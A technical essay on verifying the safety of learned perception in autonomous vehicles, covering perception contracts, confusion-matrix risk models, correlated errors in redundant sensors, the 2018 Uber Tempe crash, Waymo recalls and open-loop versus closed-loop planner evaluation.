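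This requires engineers to know the triggering conditions. For black-box systems, Vaicenavicius and colleagues write, an unlucky combination of conditions may be "impossible to prepare for by means other than brute force testing". But their own calculation treats the perception system as a black box, since it uses the system's distance estimates without considering how they were produced. The calculation can't be applied to a pure end-to-end model, which produces no distance estimates that engineers could compare with the true distances.

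### How much error a controller tolerates

In the braking example, perception is easy to specify because all that matters is whether one number falls below a threshold. For most perception tasks, nobody can define a correct answer in terms of pixels. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) instead worked backwards from the safety of the vehicle, calculating how wrong the perceived position can be before the controller does something unsafe. This gave them a set of tolerable outputs for each true position, which later researchers call a perception contract.

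Suppose a car is 50 centimetres left of the lane centre, and the controller steers it back safely if perception reports anything from 20 to 90 centimetres left. This range is the contract for that position. An error of 30 centimetres does not affect safety, but a report that the car is right of the centre breaks the contract.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a perception contract by two conditions. Let x be the true state of the car, e the surroundings (such as the weather), and R a set of safe states that the car should never leave. M(x) is the set of tolerable outputs. The function h is the perception system, g the controller, and f the motion of the car. For every x in R and every e in the operating domain:

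- Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x). Perception always produces a tolerable output.
- Correctness: f(x, g(z)) ∈ R for every z in M(x). After any tolerable output, the controller keeps the car in a safe state.

A car that starts in R then stays there. Conformance ensures that the first output is tolerable, correctness ensures that the next state is still in R, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. Feedback makes this induction necessary. The detector has to work only in safe states because the controller keeps the car in them.

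Engineers can prove correctness mathematically because it involves only the controller's code and a model of the car's motion, but they can check conformance only on samples, since no one can list everything that affects a camera image.

Hsieh and colleagues tried this on a simulated electric car that used LaneNet, a lane-detection network, to stay in its lane. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into a grid and collected at least 300 images for each cell, on three kinds of straight road, by day and at dawn. Then they calculated the largest tolerable error for each cell and used a program-analysis tool to verify the controller's code. With the finest grid, LaneNet's output was tolerable more than 90% of the time in several cells. It was tolerable more often when they tested only on two-lane roads, where the images vary less.

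Near the lane centre, however, the output was almost never tolerable. The proof required that the car's deviation not grow from one step to the next, and when a car is perfectly centred, any perception error makes the deviation grow. Hsieh and colleagues consider this failure unimportant, since a centred car is in little danger. That is plausible, but the failure means that they proved the safety of a car with an idealised perception system, not of the car with LaneNet. They also warn against treating the match rate as a probability that the vehicle is safe. They sampled all positions equally, whereas a real car spends most of its time near the centre, where the match was worst.

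Miao and colleagues show more directly what happens when conformance fails. They simulated a car following another vehicle in 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 ended safely. With real detection networks, the nine scenarios in clear weather ended safely, but the car collided or left its lane in all 45 scenarios in fog and rain.

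The researchers then used the contract in reverse while the car was driving. They inferred the set of true states that could have produced each perception output, and had the controller act as if the most dangerous of those states were the true one. If perception reported that the vehicle ahead was 30 metres away, and in fog this could mean anything from 18 to 35 metres, the car would behave as if the distance were 18 metres. The method made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and increased the average completion time by only 2.8%.

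The researchers traced the other 12 failures to states outside the inferred set, so the conformance condition did not hold. They had learned the sets from about 5,000 simulated examples, and on new data the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time, whereas the proof requires 100%. They note that any method that learns the sets from data will have the same problem.

Related work has applied the idea to aircraft. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) used learned error sets to land a quadcopter that failed to land safely without them. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented an algorithm that searches for the conditions in which a contract holds, and found that a low sun could make a camera-guided landing unsafe. Identifying such conditions may be the method's most useful result for a developer, who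 can then exclude them from the operating domain or test them more.

### From a detector's error rates to the vehicle's

Engineers cannot calculate from a contract alone how often the vehicle will crash if perception breaks that contract 1% of the time. A second group of methods calculates such probabilities from a confusion matrix, which developers routinely make to evaluate a classifier. For each true class, the matrix gives the fraction of examples that the classifier assigned to each label.

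In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) applied this to a car approaching a section of pavement that contains a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop just before the section if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. At each step it classifies the scene again, then prepares to stop if the label is "pedestrian", slows to a crawl if it is "object", and speeds up if it is "empty". In their matrix, a poor detector labels a pedestrian correctly 10 times out of 15, as an object twice and as empty three times.

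Each label leads to a known change in speed and position, so the matrix gives the probability of every possible next state. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Standard software can then calculate how likely the car is to meet each requirement.

In one case the car starts at 10 cells per step and can lose only one unit of speed per step. To stop in time, it has to get the label "pedestrian" or "object" nine times in a row, and then "pedestrian" on the last step:

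(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

The car therefore stops for the pedestrian only about 9% of the time (the paper misplaces the decimal point and prints 0.895). This calculation multiplies probabilities across steps as if they were independent, which Vaicenavicius and colleagues avoided, and here it makes the car look worse. If the detector gave the same label at every step, the car would stop 67% of the time, whenever that label was "pedestrian". Assuming independence overstates safety when one correct detection is enough and understates it when the car needs many in a row, so engineers can't treat it as a cautious default.

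The method accounts for false braking. Badithela and colleagues varied the detector's recall (the share of pedestrians it finds) and its precision (the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct). Developers often favour recall for safety. In the model, higher recall with lower precision made the car stop more reliably for pedestrians, but also more often when no pedestrian was there. The car could not meet all the requirements through high recall or high precision alone.

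Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the approach to a real network, Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. They built the matrix from 11,108 images. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network classified its heading correctly 67.5% of the time. They combined the matrix with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft's movement to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far.

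They explicitly assume that the images are independent and representative samples and that the conditions do not change later. Because the entries in the matrix are estimates, they also calculated confidence intervals, but their software could do this for at most four time steps within two hours. For these intervals, they ignored errors that never occurred in the data. For example, in 2,101 images of an aircraft turned to one side, the network never reported that it was turned to the other. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence only that such errors occur in less than 0.14% of images, a rate that could still matter in a system that processes several images a second.

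Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that a single matrix can be badly misleading. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network's accuracy on heading was 91% in bright images and 54% in dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that an aircraft which probably started straight and centred would stray too far from the centreline within 40 time steps:

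| Confusion matrix | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright images | 3.0% |
| Dark images | 55.1% |
| All images together | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and only slightly more than half the true figure for a dark one. It applies to a taxiway where the light changes at random from one moment to the next, whereas on a real taxiway darkness lasts and the errors accumulate.

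Watson and colleagues also give a rule for combining stretches of driving in different conditions. If the probability of failure is at most ε₁ in the first stretch and ε₂ in the second, it is at most 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) over both. The two terms can be multiplied because the second limit must hold for every situation in which the first stretch may leave the vehicle. This is the same assume-guarantee condition, applied to consecutive periods instead of connected parts. An extension of the rule lets engineers put an upper limit on the risk of a journey without knowing the order of the conditions in advance.

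Engineers still have to know what the conditions are. An engineer who separates bright images from dark ones but has never considered low sun will unknowingly use a matrix that pools low-sun images with others.

These case studies also describe the world with very few variables. In the lane-keeping study, the state needs only a position and a heading. On a city street, it would include the position and intentions of every nearby pedestrian and driver, and the function f would have to predict how each reacts to the car. Engineers could still measure how often a detector misses pedestrians, but to prove that the controller tolerates those misses, they would need a model of human behaviour as reliable as the model of the car's motion.

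## Independence between redundant subsystems

A detector that misses a grey mattress in one frame will probably miss it in the next, so Vaicenavicius and colleagues did not multiply miss rates across frames. Multiplication is easier to justify across different sensors. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each miss one object in 10,000, and an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Both then miss the same object once in 100 million. By the rule of three, engineers could show each separate rate with about 30,000 objects, whereas showing the joint rate directly would take 300 million. This reduction is far larger than the ninetyfold one in the braking example, but it disappears if the errors are not independent.

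### From a billion hours to a hundred thousand

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made this argument for Mobileye in 2017, in the same paper where they rejected road testing because it would take 30 billion miles. Their target is at most one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours. They count both misses, where the system treats a dangerous situation as harmless, and ghosts, where it treats a harmless situation as dangerous and the car may brake hard in front of the vehicle behind.

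Their design has three sensing subsystems, each of which decides for itself whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. Two subsystems therefore have to make the same type of mistake at once to mislead it. The calculation goes as follows:

1. In any hour, each subsystem has a probability of at most p of a miss and at most p of a ghost.
2. For any two subsystems, the probability that both miss is at most c·p². If their errors are independent, c is 1. If their errors coincide ten times as often as that, c is 10.
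3. There are three pairs of subsystems, so the majority misses with a probability of at most 3cp².
4. The same limit holds for ghosts, so the probability of either mistake is at most 6cp².

With c = 1, the target of 10⁻⁹ requires p to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one mistake per 77,000 hours. Showing this for one subsystem with 95% confidence takes about 230,000 hours of recordings without a mistake, which fits the paper's figure of around 100,000. Moderate dependence matters little because the required hours grow only with the square root of c. If c is 10, each subsystem needs about 730,000 hours.

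The calculation covers only sensing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer a separate proof that their planner never causes a crash when its information is correct, and they leave aside broken hardware and software bugs. They also assume that each subsystem can recognise every dangerous situation without help from the others. The recordings come from human drivers, so the situations in them must resemble those the automated car will meet. They argue that any reasonable planner changes these situations only slightly.

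The paper supports the remaining assumption, that c is small, with physics instead of measurements. Radar works in bad weather but can mistake irrelevant metal objects for obstacles, while cameras avoid that mistake but work poorly in bad weather. In fog, a camera tends to miss objects, whereas lidar tends to report objects that aren't there because particles in the air reflect its light. The majority is wrong only if two subsystems make the same type of mistake, so these different errors would not combine to produce a wrong majority.

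### Mobileye's two cars

Mobileye has since built two development vehicles, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each system senses all elements of the environment and builds its own complete model. In the production car, the camera system is the main system and the radar and lidar system is an added safety layer. The company says each system then needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for a car that merges its sensor data first. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) quotes chief executive Amnon Shashua comparing this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at the same moment.

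However, a majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two systems. If the car brakes whenever either system reports danger, misses become rare, but ghosts become about twice as frequent as with one system. If it brakes only when both report danger, ghosts become rare, but misses become about twice as frequent. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), a paper from Mobileye's then owner Intel, accepts more ghosts on the grounds that sudden braking causes no crash if the drivers behind keep a safe distance. Many drivers don't, and the 2017 paper counted ghosts as dangerous for that reason. Mobileye's annual report for 2025 describes a more elaborate way of settling disagreements, the Primary-Guardian-Fallback design, and says that the car fails only if two subsystems fail at the same time.

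Weast calculates that if each system fails once in 10,000 hours, both fail together once in 100 million hours. But the result depends on the unit of time, and the same calculation in minutes gives one joint failure in 6 billion hours. Squaring the hourly rate overestimates how often independent failures lasting a second overlap, since two can occur in the same hour without overlapping. It underestimates the overlap when failures last much longer than an hour, such as when mud stays on a lens all day.

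Mobileye's view of which sensors are independent has also shifted. In SAE Media's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year* (2025), company spokesman Dan Galves says that lidar and cameras share some failure modes and that radar is more independent of cameras. According to the annual report, the company's new imaging radar has "almost fully independent failure modes". The driverless Volkswagen that uses Mobileye's system carries 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars.

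### What a small correlation does

The correlation r between two subsystems' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the subsystems always fail together. If each fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the rate at which independent errors would coincide, and the second is the increase due to correlation. With p = 0.0001 and r = 0.01, the first term is 0.00000001 and the second is about 0.000001. Joint failures are therefore about a hundred times as frequent as they would be if the errors were independent, even though most statisticians would call a correlation of 0.01 negligible.

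| Correlation r | Both fail, if p = 0.0001 | Improvement over one subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Once in 100 million | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | Once in 50 million | 5,000 times |
| 0.01 | Once in 990,000 | 99 times |
| 0.25 | Once in 40,000 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | Once in 16,700 | 1.7 times |

Adding a second subsystem can't improve safety by more than a factor of 1/r, however good the subsystems are. The full benefit of redundancy requires r to be about as small as p. In Mobileye's notation, c is roughly 1 + r/p, so a c that looks modest implies an extremely small correlation. With r = 0.01 and the p calculated above, c would be almost 800, and the 2017 argument's upper bound on dangerous mistakes would rise from one per billion hours to one per 1.3 million.

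A correlation of 0.01 can arise without any connection between the subsystems. Suppose that 1% of situations are hard for both, that each fails independently in 1% of those, and that neither fails in the rest. Overall, each fails once in 10,000 situations and both fail together once in a million, so the correlation is about 0.01.

### Networks that make the same mistakes

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how strongly the errors of separate neural networks are correlated. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, and other pairs to sort small colour photographs into ten classes. They varied whether the two networks in a pair had the same training images, number of layers and method of setting initial weights.

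Only the training images affected the correlation much. For letters, the correlation was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and about 0.58 when they had no image in common. For photographs, it was about 0.74 and 0.65. The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. In the half of the letter images that produced the least uncertainty, one network's few errors almost always coincided with the other's. A car that switched to a backup network only when the first was unsure would not have caught those errors.

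The researchers then tried to train the networks to be independent by adding a penalty when one network rated the other's wrong answer as likely. The strongest penalty reduced the correlation for letters to below 0.3, but it also reduced average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked best, leaving the correlation near 0.5 and raising the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. Low correlation is not valuable in itself, since engineers could also achieve it by adding random errors to both networks.

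Giving the networks different inputs helped more. To imitate different sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues showed five networks the same three-dimensional digits from five angles. The average correlation was 0.24 without special training. Individual networks were right 70% to 82% of the time, but at least one of the five was right 97% of the time.

They also calculated how correlation affects the amount of test data needed. In their most favourable scenario, directly proving that a perception system is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent networks would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion. At the lowest correlations in their experiments, redundancy would reduce the data needed by at most a factor of ten.

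These were toy problems, and five views of a digit differ from each other much less than a camera image differs from a radar scan. In a newer study with real sensors, *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes and recorded which of 187,544 objects each one found. The correlations in the table were calculated from their counts.

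| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both would miss, if independent | Both miss | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

The miss rates are high partly because the study counted a detection only if the predicted position overlapped enough with the true one, and because it included distant and partially hidden objects. Such objects are hard for both detectors to find, which also raises the correlation between their errors. Within 10 metres, where a miss matters most, both detectors missed the same object almost twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

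Nobody can infer the correlation at an error rate of one in 10,000 from detectors that each miss 40% or more of all objects. The two studies also differ on how correlation changes with performance. Cao and colleagues' detectors had the least correlated errors at close range, where they performed best, whereas Gottschalk and colleagues' networks had the most correlated errors on the images that seemed easiest for them. But both studies found correlations at least ten times higher than 0.01, so a developer who claims a much lower value needs evidence for it.

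### Why the evidence is hard to collect

To establish that two subsystems with p = 0.0001 have a correlation below 0.01, engineers have to show that joint failures occur less than about once in a million encounters, which takes about 3 million encounters without a joint failure. Showing that the errors are close to independent, with joint failures at no more than twice the independent rate, would take 150 million. With that much data, engineers would no longer need the redundancy argument, because they would have tested the joint failure rate directly. Gottschalk and colleagues use a different calculation and also conclude that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

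Engineers can avoid some of this by collecting failures instead of waiting for them. The probability that both subsystems fail equals the probability that the camera fails times the probability that the radar fails when the camera does. If engineers gather 300 situations in which the camera misses an object and the radar finds it every time, they can be 95% confident that the radar fails in less than 1% of such cases. They can also stage camera failures on a test track with glare, dirt or darkness, but as with staged objects, the result is valid only if the staged failures resemble real ones.

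Software can also simulate the failures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds 94 types of fault to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. The tool makes it easy to test one sensor's software while another sensor's data are corrupted, but it can't be used to measure how often the faults occur together on the road.

### How far physics justifies the assumption

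Mobileye responds to the problem of data by arguing that nobody needs statistics to know that sunlight does not blind a radar. The argument is good when a fault acts on the signal itself, because cameras and lidar receive light, while radar receives radio waves with wavelengths at least roughly a thousand times longer. Possenti and colleagues describe radar as largely immune to poor lighting and resilient in bad weather, while its typical problems, such as false targets from reflected radio waves, do not affect cameras.

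But many faults do not depend on the type of wave a sensor uses. Possenti and colleagues also list software errors, miscalibration and combinations of several faults. A wrong time stamp or a knock to the roof rack could affect all the sensors at once. In the running example, the parked van hides the pedestrian from the cameras and the lidar, and largely from the radar. Training can also create a shared cause of failure. SAE Media's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033* reports that the partners use video, lidar and radar data together to establish what was on the road. This should make the labels more accurate, but an object that all the sensors missed would also be missing from the labels, so neither system would learn to detect it or be penalized for missing it.

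Sensors that rely on different physics can also be unable to do each other's jobs. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) uses the term "incomplete multisensor redundancy" for sensors that each capture a different part of the necessary information. Neither radar nor lidar can detect the colour of a traffic light. The driverless Volkswagen has an extra camera to help with traffic lights, but low sun may blind both cameras.

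A more defensible version of Mobileye's argument would separate the two kinds of cause. If q is the probability of a shared cause that defeats both subsystems, and their other errors are independent, the probability of joint failure is at most p² + q. Physics supports the p² term. With p = 0.0001, however, q must not exceed one in 100 million to preserve most of the benefit, and engineers must establish this by examining the design for shared causes. ISO 21448 includes a redundancy argument in an annex, but *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains that developers must first check the channels for shared failure modes or account for the dependence in their statistics. Analyzing a design for shared causes requires detailed knowledge of the system's internal structure and can miss causes that nobody has thought of.

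### Two end-to-end models

The formula for joint failure contains only p and r, so it applies to any two subsystems, however they work internally. It does not apply to a single end-to-end model, even one fed by many cameras and radars, because the car has only one network that can fail. Gottschalk and colleagues classify a network that merges data from all the sensors as a design that engineers can only test directly. The redundancy argument could in principle apply to two separately trained end-to-end models.

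Combining the outputs of two end-to-end driving models is harder than combining those of two detectors. If two detectors disagree about whether a pedestrian is there, one of them is wrong, but two different driving plans can both be safe. If one model steers left around a stopped van and the other steers right, the average of their plans goes straight into the van. The car needs either a separate rule for deciding which plan is dangerous, or models that also output an assessment of whether the situation is dangerous, as in Mobileye's 2017 design. Models with this extra output are no longer purely end-to-end.

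Measuring p is also more expensive, because a model that drives needs closed-loop tests. Each model would have to drive alone for tens of thousands of hours. Even then, the measured rate might not hold when one model drives and the other monitors, because the monitoring model would encounter situations that its own driving would never have led to.

The correlation is likely to be the main obstacle. Two camera-based models trained on the same fleet's videos would have the same blind spots and imitate the same human habits. The results for letters and photographs suggest a correlation closer to 0.5 than to 0.01. At 0.5, the second model would halve the failure rate, which might well justify its cost but would save almost no testing. The case for independence would be stronger for a camera-based model paired with a radar-based one, trained on separate recordings.

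Another option is to pair an end-to-end model with a modular stack. Mobileye's annual report lists the combination of "decomposable and end-to-end architectures" among the company's redundancies. Gottschalk and colleagues found that changing only the architecture barely reduced the correlation, but their networks differed by only one layer, far less than a modular stack differs from an end-to-end model.

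## Safety as a property of the whole vehicle in traffic

Mobileye's redundancy argument is about subsystems that fail, but a vehicle can also crash when every part meets its specification. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built a theory of accidents around such cases. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2016) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so their program shut down the engines and the spacecraft crashed. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident.

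Leveson concludes that safety and reliability are different properties. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specification over time and under given conditions, and engineers can measure it for a single valve. Safety "can be determined only in the context of the whole". A driver who brakes too late can hit the car in front even though the brakes have not failed. Conversely, a system with unreliable parts can be safe if their failures leave it in a safe state.

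### What the thesis rules out

The claim that safety belongs to the whole system can mean at least three things, which affect compositional arguments differently.

| What the thesis could mean | Premise that it defeats |
|---|---|
| Safety cannot be defined for a part alone | None |
| Safety cannot be predicted from the parts, even with a model of how they interact | That the parts' specifications together imply the claim about the vehicle |
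| Safety cannot be predicted from the parts without a model of how they interact | That the parts' assumptions hold once engineers connect them, if nobody has analysed the connections |

The certification company DNV writes in *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1* that components "do not possess the property 'safety'". This is correct as a point about definition, but it does little to weaken a compositional argument, which needs claims about component performance, such as "the detector reports the pedestrian within 0.3 seconds".

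A component's performance also depends on context more than the valve example suggests. Leveson acknowledges in a footnote that surroundings such as excessive heat can affect a component's reliability, but holds that engineers can still measure its basic reliability in isolation. For learned perception, the surroundings can matter as much as the component, as Watson and colleagues found when they separated bright images of a taxiway from dark ones.

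Engineers can sometimes predict safety from the parts, so compositional arguments cannot all be dismissed on the ground that such prediction is impossible. For example, engineers can calculate from the detector's delay and the brakes' strength that a car will stop before it reaches a pedestrian. Leveson's own method also requires engineers to predict dangerous interactions and design constraints against them. On the lander, the constraint was that the engines stay on until the craft reaches the surface. *Beyond Normal Accidents* accepts that engineers usually cannot foresee every accident in a complex system, but argues that they can prevent whole classes of accidents by analysing hazards. However, according to the blog essay *safe by design* (2020), many researchers in resilience engineering deny that design alone can make a system safe.

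The remaining claim is that predicting safety requires a model of the interactions. Good test scores for each part are therefore not enough on their own. A safety argument can still hold if it includes explicit contracts between the parts and those contracts describe what actually happens, including what other people on the road do.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's logs. The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away, and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

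| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
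| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from the object's previous positions and the typical goal of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would usually continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the previous positions and treated the woman as a new object, usually a stationary one, although she was walking across the road the whole time. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and according to the NTSB it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

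At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds, it calculated that it no longer could, and that avoiding a collision would take harder braking than its design allowed. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so in such emergencies the system withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. After that second, it would brake at its permitted maximum only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce its severity. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

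The logged speeds show that the system did not use the time it had to stop the car. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres away. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared, the system's maximum, would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph.

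The Volvo also lost a layer of redundancy because of incompatible interfaces. Its own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

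The Tempe crash was only partly a component interaction accident. Perception misclassified the woman, so it failed under a specification that required correct classifications. But it located her early enough that prediction could have extrapolated her path despite the wrong labels, if it had kept her previous positions. Discarding those positions would have done less harm if the labels had been stable, and a one-second delay would have mattered less if the system had detected the danger three seconds earlier. In terms of a compositional argument, prediction relied on stable classifications that perception did not guarantee. The operating domain was also wrong, because people do cross roads away from crosswalks.

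Whole-system testing had not prevented the crash either. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times. Even if no one had died in those 560,000 miles, the rule of three shows only that the death rate was below about 5.4 per million miles, or about 500 times the human rate. An engineer could have learned from the design, without any driving, what happens to an object's previous positions when its label changes. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep those positions and to brake even when it could only soften an impact. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's own system was driving.

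### Waymo and the school buses

A more recent case fits Leveson's description better. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains how this happened. Waymo's cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a stopped car as blocking the bus and moved the car.

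The feature had not changed, and the new prediction method might well have scored better than the old one in tests of prediction alone. The fault was in the priority between two rules, since a car should stay put for a stopped school bus even if its software calculates that the car is in the way. This also limits the argument for reusing earlier miles when a change affects only one module, because a change confined to the prediction code may still alter the behavior of every function that uses the predictions.

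Waymo found the problem by monitoring its fleet. Its engineers investigated a rise in such incidents in October, and the company updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. By then, police had issued 12 citations. No car had hit anyone, so the problem would not have appeared in Waymo's crash rate.

Even with full access to the logs, it can be hard to tell whether a part or an interaction was at fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that drove into freeway construction zones. On one day in May, seven of them passed between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The remedy therefore changed both recognition and priorities, and all the cars had it by the end of June. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California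 bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes in November.

### How a plan changes what the sensors see

Engineers developed end-to-end models partly to avoid problems between modules. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj et al., 2025), a paper from Nvidia, lists complex interfaces and errors that cascade from one module to the next as the main weaknesses of modular stacks. An end-to-end model has no hand-built interface where prediction could discard a pedestrian's earlier positions. But every driving system also interacts with the road, because its plan changes what its sensors record next and how other people behave.

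This feedback can make small errors grow. Suppose a planner trained on human driving makes ten decisions a second and gets 0.01% of them wrong in situations that human drivers get into. Over one minute of recorded driving, it makes 600 decisions and an average of 0.06 errors. On the road, an error might take the car somewhere human drivers rarely go, such as halfway across a lane marking, where the planner has had little training. In the worst case, it then gets every later decision wrong. There is a 6% chance that this starts within the minute, on average about halfway through, so the expected number of errors is about 18.

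With an error rate of ε over T decisions, a planner's expected number of errors is εT on recordings but can reach about εT²/2 on the road. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound that also grows with the square of T. Real planners usually do better than the worst case because feedback can also correct errors. When the car drifts 20 centimetres to the left, the next image shows the drift, and the planner can steer back if it has learned how. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe how ChauffeurNet's developers added artificial deviations to the model's training to teach it to recover.

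An open-loop test misses both effects and can also penalise good driving. For example, a planner that brakes for a pedestrian a second earlier than the human driver did gets a worse score, even though braking earlier is more cautious.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compares how closely various driving networks matched recorded actions in open-loop tests with how well they drove in a simulator. Two networks with the same average open-loop error could drive very differently. The open-loop results predicted driving performance more accurately when the researchers chose the recordings and the error measure carefully.

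Later work found a sharper conflict. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues tested planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving data that scores planners out of 100:

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, with traffic that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Small network that sees only the lane's centreline and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
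| Rule-based planner | 42 | 92 |

The small network had the best open-loop score of all the planners, although it had no information about other road users and so would have planned the same path whether or not a pedestrian was standing in it.

Some open-loop scores agree more closely with closed-loop simulation than others. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Wei Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues reported that the best existing open-loop method accounted for 70% of the variation between planners in closed-loop simulation (R² = 0.7). They raised R² to 0.8 by adding artificial camera views from positions that the car might have reached if it had driven differently. Guan and colleagues therefore direct their criticism at scores that measure only the distance from the recorded path, which they say provide limited evidence of safe driving.

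These correlations show how well a test ranks planners, which helps a developer choose between two versions, but not how often the chosen planner will crash. A test could rank twenty planners perfectly even if all twenty would hit the pedestrian behind the van. The closed-loop results also came from simulators, so the comparison applies to real roads only if the simulators are realistic.

### One missed pedestrian and ten missed cars

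Scores for perception alone have a similar weakness. Suppose engineers test two detectors on a street scene with 100 objects. One misses only a pedestrian standing in the car's path, so it scores 99%. The other finds the pedestrian but misses ten parked cars, so it scores 90%. The first detector scores higher but causes a crash. Separate scores for pedestrians and cars would help, but they would still give a pedestrian in the car's path the same weight as one walking away on the far pavement.

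Weast proposes counting a sensing error as a failure only if it prevents the car from responding as a formal model of safe driving requires. By that standard, it does not matter if the car fails to recognise an object 50 metres off the road, or misses an object in one frame out of 60, as long as it still responds correctly.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) made the planner itself the judge in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They ran a planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measured how much its plans changed. If p(a) is the probability of action a given the true objects, and q(a) the probability given the detected ones, the difference is

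D = Σ p(a) ln[p(a) / q(a)]

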